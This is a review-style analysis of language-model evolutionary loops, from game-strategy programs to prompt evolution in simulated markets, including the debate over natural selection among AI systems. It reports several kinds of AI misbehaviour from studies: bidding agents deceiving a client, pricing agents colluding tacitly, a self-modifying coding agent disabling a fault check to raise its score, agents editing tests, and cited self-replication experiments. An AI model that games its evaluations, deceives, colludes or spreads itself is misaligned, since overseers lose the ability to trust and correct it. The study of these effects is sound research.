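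The comments in the code are less reliable than the code. The poker program's opening comment describes a "bravery" parameter that adapts to the opponent, but the program has no such parameter. In the rock-paper-scissors program, the comments describe one predictor as the most critical. This predictor copies whichever of five methods has been working best, but for one of the five, it looks up past moves in a different format from the one in which the program stored them. The lookup finds nothing, so the predictor makes no prediction whenever that method is in the lead. The program still plays well because it has 31 other predictors, so match results alone would be unlikely to reveal the fault.

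Hennes and colleagues didn't test how easily people can read the programs. They could ask programmers to predict a program's moves from its code, and compare the programmers' accuracy with and without the comments.

### Where the guarantee fails

PSRO extends an older method called double oracle, which requires exact best responses. In a finite game, double oracle must end in a Nash equilibrium, because each round adds at least one new strategy until no better response exists. But it may have to add every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially.

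Approximate responses are acceptable if their error has a known limit. *Online Double Oracle* (2021) proves that if every response scores within ε of the best one, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating from the final result. But a program written by a language model has no such known limit. Suppose the model did not produce scissors in the second round of the example. The loop would stop with paper and a measured exploitability of 0, when the true value is 2. This error is easy to notice in rock-paper-scissors, but not among programs that play 1,000 rounds, because nobody can list all the alternatives.

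When a search finds no better response to a mixture, Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, recommend concluding only that the search failed to refute that the mixture is an equilibrium, given the resources spent on it. A stronger model would probably write better responses, but if it also found none that beat the mixture, that still wouldn't prove that none exists.

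A strategy can be proved to be a best response if it reaches a score known to be the best conceivable. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) gives an example with a learned defence. The number of captures can't fall below zero, so a defence that allows none must be a best response. This check is rarely possible in poker or in long matches against adaptive programs.

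Even an exact equilibrium can be a bad outcome when players could gain by cooperating. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a PSRO run that starts with Always Defect stops immediately, because no strategy scores higher against Always Defect than Always Defect itself. The exploitability is 0, and both players earn 1 point a round. A run that starts with Tit for Tat also stops immediately if matches are likely to be long, but both players then earn 3 points a round. Someone who wants cooperative agents has to choose the starting strategies carefully or measure more than exploitability. Both of CSRO's test games were purely competitive, so it is unknown which outcome a language model would tend to reach.

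### Keeping programs because they are different

A loop that selects only for performance can get stuck improving one kind of program. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, compared three ways to search for strategies in a game with two unequal sides. (Foundation models are large, broadly trained models, a category that includes language models.)

The vanilla version refines programs for performance. It keeps one program per side and tests each only against the newest opponent. It then shows the model both programs and their result, and asks for a better version of each in turn.

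The novelty-search version keeps an archive for each side and ignores performance when it decides what to store. To add a program, it follows these steps:

1. It picks one program from each side at random and plays them against each other.
2. It shows GPT-4o both programs, their score and a few similar programs from the archive, and asks for something different.
3. GPT-4o corrects the new program until it runs.
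4. An embedding model turns the program's code into a list of 64 numbers, and the system finds the archived programs with the closest lists.
5. GPT-4o compares the new program with these neighbours and judges whether it is really new. If so, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The quality-diversity version combines the two aims. A program that GPT-4o judges to be new joins the archive however well it plays. Otherwise, the program and its closest neighbour in the archive each play against the other side's archive, and only the better one stays. A weak but unusual program can therefore survive and serve as a starting point for later programs, while each familiar kind improves.

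The Core War experiments also protected unusual programs, but Kumar and colleagues had to choose which features counted as different, such as the number of threads. The test used here requires no such choice, which is useful when nobody knows which differences will matter. But it compares programs' code rather than how they play, so two programs that behave identically may both count as new if their code looks different enough.

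A program's label can differ greatly from its behaviour. One published evader is meant to escape a pursuer using Q-learning, a standard method for learning from rewards. But its reward is the negative of its distance to the pursuer, so it learns to get closer. A judge looking for new ideas could still reasonably accept it as the first evader that learns.

### The pursuit game

The game, Car Tag, takes place on an unlimited plane. The pursuer covers 0.01 units per step and the evader 0.006, but the pursuer can't turn sharply, while the evader can change direction at will. The pursuer has 1,000 steps to catch the evader, and each pair plays 100 games from random starting positions. Every method began with one handwritten program per side and produced 250 programs per side. The handwritten pursuer steers towards the evader's current position, and the handwritten evader changes direction at random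 every 20 steps.

Dharna and colleagues entered each method's best pursuer and best evader in a tournament with stronger human-designed programs. They also included an "open-loop" control, which gave GPT-4o its previous program but no results. They published the Elo ratings as a chart and summarised it as follows:

| Method | Best pursuer | Best evader |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | Better than two human designs | Highest rating of all |
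| Novelty search | At least equal to human designs | Weak |
| Quality-diversity | Equal to or better than two human designs | Equal to the human design Turn90 |
| Open loop | Better than two human designs | Weak |

Statistical tests could not rule out chance as the cause of the differences. According to the supplement, the vanilla version's evaders were poor overall, so its champion may have been an exception.

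The open-loop result suggests that much of the pursuers' skill came from GPT-4o's existing knowledge. Dharna and colleagues offer the same explanation, since textbooks and public code cover this kind of control problem thoroughly. The best pursuers planned ahead with tree search or a small evolutionary search of their own, while the best evaders used simple rules, such as estimating where the pursuer was coming from and moving away.

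To measure variety, Dharna and colleagues reduced the embeddings of all the programs to two dimensions and divided the map into 625 cells. The two methods that look for novelty filled more cells than the other two (p = 0.004 for pursuers and 0.007 for evaders). With only three runs per method, these p-values must come from pooling the methods into two groups. The comparison favours the novelty methods because it measures variety with the same kind of embedding that they use to find neighbours. A map based on results against a fixed set of opponents, like the one Kumar and colleagues used for Core War, would test whether the programs also play differently.

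A combined measure, the QD-score, averages the best win rate in each cell and counts empty cells as zero. A high QD-score does not guarantee a strong champion. Filling 100 cells with programs that win 60% of their games would score 0.096, while filling 200 cells with programs that win 40% would score 0.128. Quality-diversity had the highest average QD-score for both sides, but its lead was significant only for evaders.

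Dharna and colleagues also tried evolving the code without a language model. General random edits never produced a program that ran. With handcrafted edits, about half of the programs ran, but after 100,000 iterations the pursuers had filled only four archive cells and the evaders two.

### Costs and benefits compared with copying winners

The table compares the minimum work needed to add 20 programs to one starting program. It assumes the model's first attempt always runs, and it leaves out calls for summarising opponents. A pairing is one program against another, however many games they play.

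| Method | Model calls | Pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting against the newest champion | 20 | 20 |
| Rewriting against the whole archive | 20 | 210 |
| CSRO, single attempt | 20 | 210 |
| CSRO, refinement | 20 to 220 | 210, plus tests against the mixture |
| Quality-diversity self-play | 40 | 20, plus two per archived opponent for each program that is not new |

CSRO's payoff table needs no more pairings than a plain archive in which each new program meets all the earlier ones. Solving a table of this size for the equilibrium weights takes very little extra computing. Using the weights may even reduce the number of matches during refinement, because a candidate has to face only the opponents with weight in the mixture. But playing the games still takes more computing than any other part of neural PSRO, according to *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026), and the number of pairings grows with the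 square of the number of programs.

The saving reduces coverage. Hennes and colleagues suggest that the equilibrium often puts most of its weight on the newest program. The mixture is then hardly broader than a single champion, although the older programs remain in the table and regain weight if a newcomer loses to them. This may be why showing the model the five opponents with the most weight generally worked better than showing it only those above a threshold. An archive with equal weights keeps testing against every old opponent, but many of those matches are against programs that no serious rival would use.

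Quality-diversity needs a second model call to judge each program's novelty. It also needs many more matches when a program is not new, since the program and its neighbour must both face the opposing archive. With 100 opponents in that archive, one such contest takes 200 pairings. The extra computation produces a varied set of starting points, which matters most when the model's first ideas are poor. In Car Tag the first ideas were good, and the vanilla version produced champions of similar strength with much less computation.

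Refinement needs at most 220 model calls in all, while Gemma and Chinchilla needed 1,000 for every match of rock-paper-scissors. The AlphaEvolve version uses many more calls, but Hennes and colleagues don't give the number, so it is unclear how much of its advantage in poker comes from extra search.

No experiment has compared these methods on the same game with the same budget. They could be combined, because PSRO determines which opponents matter and quality-diversity supplies different programs to rewrite. Dharna and colleagues propose using ideas from a variant of PSRO to choose which archived programs the model should build on.

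## Traits that selection changes without being asked to

Builders usually judge a rewriting loop by its final score, but selecting for that score can also change many other properties of the programs or prompts. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They evolved system prompts, the standing instructions a language model receives before any question, rather than programs for a game. All their agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts.

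### A market that charges by the token

Each population has 20 agents and lasts 25 rounds. In every round all the agents get the same arithmetic problem, which consists of two multiplications of five-digit numbers and a subtraction. An agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. Its costs depend on the market:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units, and writing is free.
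- In the token market, every token the agent writes (a word or part of a word) costs 1 unit, and wrong answers are free.

An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population. Claude creates its replacement by rewriting, "with variation", the prompt of a survivor chosen at random from the five most profitable. The agents are not told the payment rule, their results or that they can go bankrupt, and neither is Claude when it rewrites the prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times.

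An agent that repeated the average results of the first round would lose just over 200 units a round in either market and go bankrupt in the fifth. To break even, it would need to answer 80% of the problems correctly in the accuracy market, or write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the token market.

The table also includes a control without selection. The p-values are for the difference between round 1 and round 25, corrected for the study's twelve tests.

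| | Accuracy | p | Tokens per answer | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 0.016 | 312 → 443 | 0.016 |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 0.020 | 309 → 160 | 0.016 |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 0.117 | 310 → 383 | 0.129 |

Each market produced the trait it rewarded, but accuracy also collapsed in the token market, where right and wrong answers earned the same. The successful prompts there contained instructions to answer at once and show no working, such as "You are a silent calculator". Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's extended thinking, so it could only work through a problem in the text it wrote. An agent that followed such a prompt had to more or less guess the result of two long multiplications.

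The token market would have been a poor choice for a customer who wanted correct answers, even judged by its own measure, token use. In the first round, the agents wrote about 835 tokens per correct answer. By the last round, they wrote about 1,600 in the token market and about 470 in the accuracy market.

### Why accuracy fell with the token count

In the experiment, agents that were more accurate also tended to use more tokens. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, where 1 would be a perfect straight line, and between 0.78 and 0.82 within each of the three conditions. Because it also appeared in the condition without selection, it comes from the way the model does arithmetic and not from the markets.

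The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold described in 1983 how to measure selection on correlated traits. In the simplest case, where selection acts on only one trait, copies inherit both traits faithfully and the relation between them is a straight line,

change in the unpriced trait = change in the priced trait × (covariance of the two / variance of the priced trait)

The fraction is the slope of the line that predicts a second trait from the trait under direct selection. If the slope is zero, selection on the first trait doesn't change the second. Otherwise, the second trait changes too.

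Here the slope differed between the token and accuracy markets. In the token market, accuracy fell 27 points as token use fell by 149, or about 0.18 points per token. In the accuracy market, accuracy rose 57 points with 131 extra tokens, or 0.44 points per token. Accuracy can't fall below zero, which limits the loss. The accuracy market could also spread prompts that made better use of each token, which selection in the token market would not favor.

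Someone who builds game-playing programs could look for such correlations before starting an evolutionary loop by having the model write a few hundred programs, running them without selection, and checking which other properties go with a high score. These might include how often a program defects first, how long its code is, and how it treats opponents that never retaliate. The check could miss some correlations, because later rewrites may combine properties in ways that the first sample doesn't. It also wouldn't find handshakes, which spread because they raise fitness directly.

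### Selection or the habits of the rewriting model?

The control had no payments or bankruptcies. Each round, rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents replaced two others, also chosen at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though the rise is not significant after correction for multiple tests (uncorrected p = 0.039). It may be due to chance, or Claude may tend to make prompts longer and more careful when asked to vary them.

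The Price equation, a standard identity in evolutionary theory, separates the effect of selection from the effect of such a habit:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × d)/w̄

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, and w is the number of successors it has in the next round, counting itself if it survives. w̄ is the average of w across agents, and d is an agent's successors' average z minus its own. The first term is selection, which is positive when agents with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term is the change that rewriting introduces.

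Suppose half the agents have an accuracy of 20% and half have 60%, for an average of 40%. If each of the more accurate agents leaves two exact copies and the others leave none, the average rises to 60%, and all of the change is in the first term. If every agent instead leaves one rewritten copy that is 20 points more accurate, the average also rises to 60%, but all of the change is in the second term. A chart of average accuracy would look the same in both cases.

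In the control, strategies are removed and copied at random, so the first term is zero on average and any consistent trend must come from rewriting. Comparing the markets with the control therefore changes the estimate of selection's effect.

| | Change since round 1 | Difference from the control in round 25 | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the accuracy market | +57 points | +27 points | 0.041 |
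| Accuracy in the token market | −27 points | −57 points | 0.005 |
| Tokens in the accuracy market | +131 | +60 | 0.212 |
| Tokens in the token market | −149 | −223 | 0.002 |

Without the control, the estimated improvement from selection in the accuracy market would be more than twice as large, and the estimated damage from selection in the token market would be less than half as large. The longer answers in the accuracy market may be unrelated to selection.

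The control probably overcorrects for the accuracy market. A bias in rewriting builds up with each rewrite, and the control replaced two agents a round while the accuracy market replaced an average of 0.74. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the control's rate to match the token market, which replaced 1.99. A second control with fewer replacements would give a fairer estimate of the effect of selection in the accuracy market, which might be larger than 27 points.

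Vallinder and Hughes could not separate these two causes in their donor game, which is why Pilgrim and colleagues added the control. It would be just as useful in a loop that rewrites game strategies, and would take only one more run. In that run, the loop makes the same number of rewrites but picks the parents at random, so any trend that remains comes from the model.

### One founder left

Selection also reduced the number of founding agents with living descendants.

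| | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Largest lineage's share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Token market | 1.3 | 93% |
| Accuracy market | 5.1 | 47% |
| No selection | 6.7 | 32% |

In 8 of the 10 token-market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder. This didn't happen in any control run, although the control replaced agents at about the same rate. Drift alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 lineages, and selection in the token market eliminated nearly all the rest.

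Agents with the same founder still differ because Claude rewrites the prompt each time, though the study does not measure how much the final prompts differ. Anything useful in the other 19 founding prompts is lost unless a rewrite happens to reintroduce it. If customers in the token market started fining wrong answers after round 25, the population would have to recover careful working from prompts that forbid it. The trend in the control suggests that Claude might restore it fairly quickly, but a trait that the rewriting model tends not to add could take much longer to return. Changing the payment rule halfway through a run would test this.

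### Deception and collusion after prompt rewriting

Two other experiments from 2026 found that prompts acquired harmful traits under competition. In both, a model reads the record of past sessions and revises a prompt. The revision replaces the old version, so there is no selection among rival versions in a population. The agents also know their goal, unlike those in the market experiment.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder has a private profile of its real abilities, costs and deadlines. A client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders claim and picks a winner. An auditor, also GPT-4o, sees the profiles as well and counts the false claims. After one session, the bidder reflects on it and rewrites its own instructions once.

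The table gives averages over the six models in the study, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, when their instructions did not mention deception.

| | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| False claims per session | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Turns that contain deception | 48% | 63% |

The models were already making false claims in most sessions before any rewriting, and rewriting spread the deception over more turns. The share of bids won grew sixfold while the number of false claims grew by about a tenth, so the bidders may have won more mainly because they had learned what the client wanted to hear about.

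Ying and colleagues also steered some of the rewrites towards honesty and others towards deception. Gemini won every bid when guided towards honesty. The honesty-guided Gemini and Kimi scored 5.3 to 5.4 on "deception intensity", which the paper defines as the number of false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after unguided rewriting. Ying and colleagues therefore describe honesty as needing more intense rhetoric to succeed. But by their definition, the "honest" bidders made more false claims than the unguided ones, and in fewer turns, so they are a poor test of whether honesty can win.

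The evidence that deception transfers better to new settings is also weak. Ying and colleagues tested strategies written for one scenario in nine others. Deception-guided Qwen won in all nine, and honesty-guided Qwen won in 67%, which would be six of nine. If each scenario counts as one trial, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five.

Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that rare newcomers can't displace. Testing that would require putting a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones and copying agents according to their success. Instead, each agent rewrote its instructions once, which can't show stability. The study also had no control in which agents rewrote their instructions without seeing how the session went, so part of the change could be a tendency of the models, like the drift towards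 careful prompts in the market experiment.

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied two sellers that set prices in a simulated market for 30 periods at a time. Both sellers were GPT-5.2 and could see each other's prices but couldn't communicate. They shared one prompt of strategic advice, which the model revised three times, once after each round of four markets, using both sellers' records.

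The sellers charged more than the competitive price even before the first revision. Revising the advice did not significantly change their total profit, but it brought each seller's profit closer to what it would earn if the two acted as a monopoly (p = 0.03), and prices became steadier. Similar behaviour appeared in four markets not used in the revisions. The final advice is to keep a steady discount relative to the rival, avoid matching the rival's price exactly and stop testing higher prices after a few poor results. An earlier version included raising prices when the rival's prices drift up. Two sellers who both follow such advice can raise their prices together, even though neither version mentions collusion.

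This collusion is a doubtful example of a side effect, because Tian's optimiser is designed to maximise the sellers' combined profit, which is by definition highest at monopoly prices. The sellers also share a source of advice, which real competitors normally would not. The experiment would better test whether competition alone leads to collusion if each seller had its own advice and each optimiser received only its own seller's profit.

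Collusion between language models can also be easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion, with no explanation of how, brought prices down to almost the cost of production, below the level at which two competing sellers would be expected to settle. Such an instruction may not last in a loop that rewrites whole prompts, because a version without it could earn more and spread. Tian's loop leaves a basic prompt untouched and revises only an added part, so a builder who uses that design can protect safety instructions by putting them in the basic prompt. Neither study tested whether revisions to the added part would come to work around them.

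### Faults in the score itself

In the token market, the accounts were correct, but the payment rule left out something a customer would care about. A loop can also raise its score through a scoring error, without getting any better at the task. This is a form of reward hacking, which means obtaining a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that their result only resembles reward hacking, since no agent knew of any reward. That is true, but the researchers wrote the payment rule, and from their side it worked as an incomplete fitness function.

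The best-known case from a rewriting loop is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system in which a coding agent modifies its own code and an archive stores the variants. Its developers reported that one variant raised its score by disabling the check for a fault instead of fixing the fault. Developers of newer coding agents have described similar behaviour, such as changing a test so that the code passes it.

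The same thing can happen in a tournament of game programs. Suppose the tournament software gives both players the same list of past moves, and a program can edit that list. The program could defect in every round and then change the list to show that it had cooperated. Tit for Tat, which uses only the list, would keep cooperating. Over 200 rounds the cheating program would score 1,000 points, instead of the 600 it would get by cooperating honestly, provided the software adds up the points as the moves are made. Selection would copy the cheating program faster than any real improvement in the population.

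Held-out opponents would not expose this program if they played in the same faulty software, since the trick works on any opponent that reads the list. A builder needs a second, separately written scorer that replays the final matches from its own record. Giving each player a private copy of the history and running the two programs in separate processes also helps. Correlated traits need a different remedy. Fixing the scorer would not have preserved accuracy in the token market, because someone first had to decide that accuracy mattered and measure it.

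### The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

These experiments bear on a larger argument about whether competition will make AI systems dangerous. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because companies and armies under competitive pressure will adopt whatever works best. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

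In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the theme in a paper whose abstract appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. The main critics are the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, who answer Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine?*. Boudry has since debated Müller, Szathmáry and Steels in the journal *PNAS* and on his website.

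In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry calls selection a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether biological or digital. He finds the argument that selection could make AI dangerous more convincing than the rival argument that any sufficiently intelligent system would seek power because power helps with almost every goal. But he disputes that AI systems are undergoing the relevant kind of selection.

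Hendrycks argues that AI systems easily meet the three conditions for natural selection, which are variation, inheritance and selection. Companies customise their agents, base new ones on old ones and copy the designs that sell. Pilgrim and colleagues built the same conditions into their market experiment. It shows that these conditions are enough to change behaviour within 25 rounds, but not how strongly they hold in the AI industry.

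**Does a language model have anything at stake?** Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that real deception requires a "locus of interest", something whose future spread depends on whether the deception succeeds. A moth's genes have this, because moths with better disguises leave more offspring. He says a deployed language model does not, because its propagation doesn't depend on fooling anyone. That is a fair description of the model, but the thing that spreads may be a prompt. In the token market, the number of copies of a prompt depended directly on how it made the model behave. If users copied the prompts of whichever bidding agent won the most contracts, a deceptive prompt would have a stake in Boudry's sense, even though the model would not. The prompt would still be far from having drives of its own.

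**Does selection favour selfishness?** Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps an agent's own information to spread, often at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. The silent calculators were selfish by that definition, because they prospered by taking payment for useless answers. But the accuracy market used the same model, rewriting instruction and bankruptcy rule, and it produced agents that a customer would want. In the game experiments, aggressive strategies did worse than chance in two-player games without noise, while selfish ones took over in groups of 64. Selection favoured whatever the payoffs rewarded, so the premise that it favours selfishness also needs evidence that real markets tend to reward harmful behaviour.

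Hendrycks gives two reasons to expect this. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must not break the law, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. A product can also spread because it looks useful, even if it isn't. Both arguments assume that buyers and regulators often fail to notice.

**Does human control make selection safe?** Boudry and Friederich treat evolution as less Darwinian when intelligent agents direct it more. Boudry compares today's AI systems to dogs, which people have bred for the traits they wanted. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, object that breeding can go wrong too. The breeder of a complex AI system can judge it only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a system that fails on average once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing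 1,000 tests.

Boudry grants that developers may no longer understand what they are selecting, but points out that people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, because breeding dogs for flat faces has left several breeds with trouble breathing, a correlated trait like the lost accuracy. Researchers in the market experiment also acted as breeders, controlling every payment and every copy, and still produced a trait that nobody had selected for. But the harm was bad arithmetic rather than a struggle for control, so Boudry could accept the result without changing his mind about domination. None of these experiments can detect rare failures, because their populations are small and they test only ordinary behaviour.

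**Could AI systems escape from human selection?** Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to, and others where they exploited security flaws to spread to new machines. They say that this is not yet a result of evolution but could lead to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry, on the other side of the debate, supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. He expects that drives such as self-preservation could emerge in the wild, but only after something like millions of rounds of selection. None of the loops tests whether AI systems could escape from human selection, because in every one the researchers' own software did the copying and could have stopped at any time. No one measured self-preservation either, and the agents in the market experiment weren't told that they could go bankrupt.

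Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious harm. Boudry replies that the principle ignores what is lost by forgoing a technology, citing nuclear power and genetically modified crops. Further experiments of this kind would not settle that disagreement, because it is about how to act under uncertainty. They could be more useful to Rana and Singh, who want regulators to have a measurable test for when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls (*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, 2026).

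### Do buyers and developers select in this way?

The most important gap between the experiments and the argument is how customers behave. In the token market, the customer pays for every answer without checking any. In the bidding arena, the client chooses based on the bidders' claims and never sees the work. Both experiments that produced useless or deceptive agents had therefore removed the usual ways a buyer would discover the problem. Pilgrim and colleagues acknowledge that such agents should do worse where customers verify the results, but add that in some fields verification is impossible or nobody bothers.

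Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much checking would reverse the direction of selection in the token market. Suppose the customer checks some answers at random and fines the wrong ones 500 units each. Agents like those at the end of the accuracy market write 283 more tokens per answer than the silent calculators, but they are wrong 84 percentage points less often. The fines they avoid outweigh the extra tokens only if the customer checks more than about two thirds of the answers. With a fine of 5,000 units, checking about 7% would be enough. An experiment could find the rate of checking at which selection reverses for tasks more realistic than arithmetic.

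Developers also differ from the loops in that they can change the rule. A company that saw its agents' accuracy fall to 10% would stop rewarding short answers without waiting 25 rounds. It might also retrain the model so that short answers were more accurate, which would weaken the correlation itself. Boudry and Friederich rely on this kind of foresight, which all the experiments leave out. Foresight works only for traits that somebody is watching. A manager who sees the monthly bill for tokens but has no record of errors is in much the same position as the token market. An experiment could test this by letting a person or another model revise the payment rule every few rounds, and varying which of the agents' traits the reviser can see.
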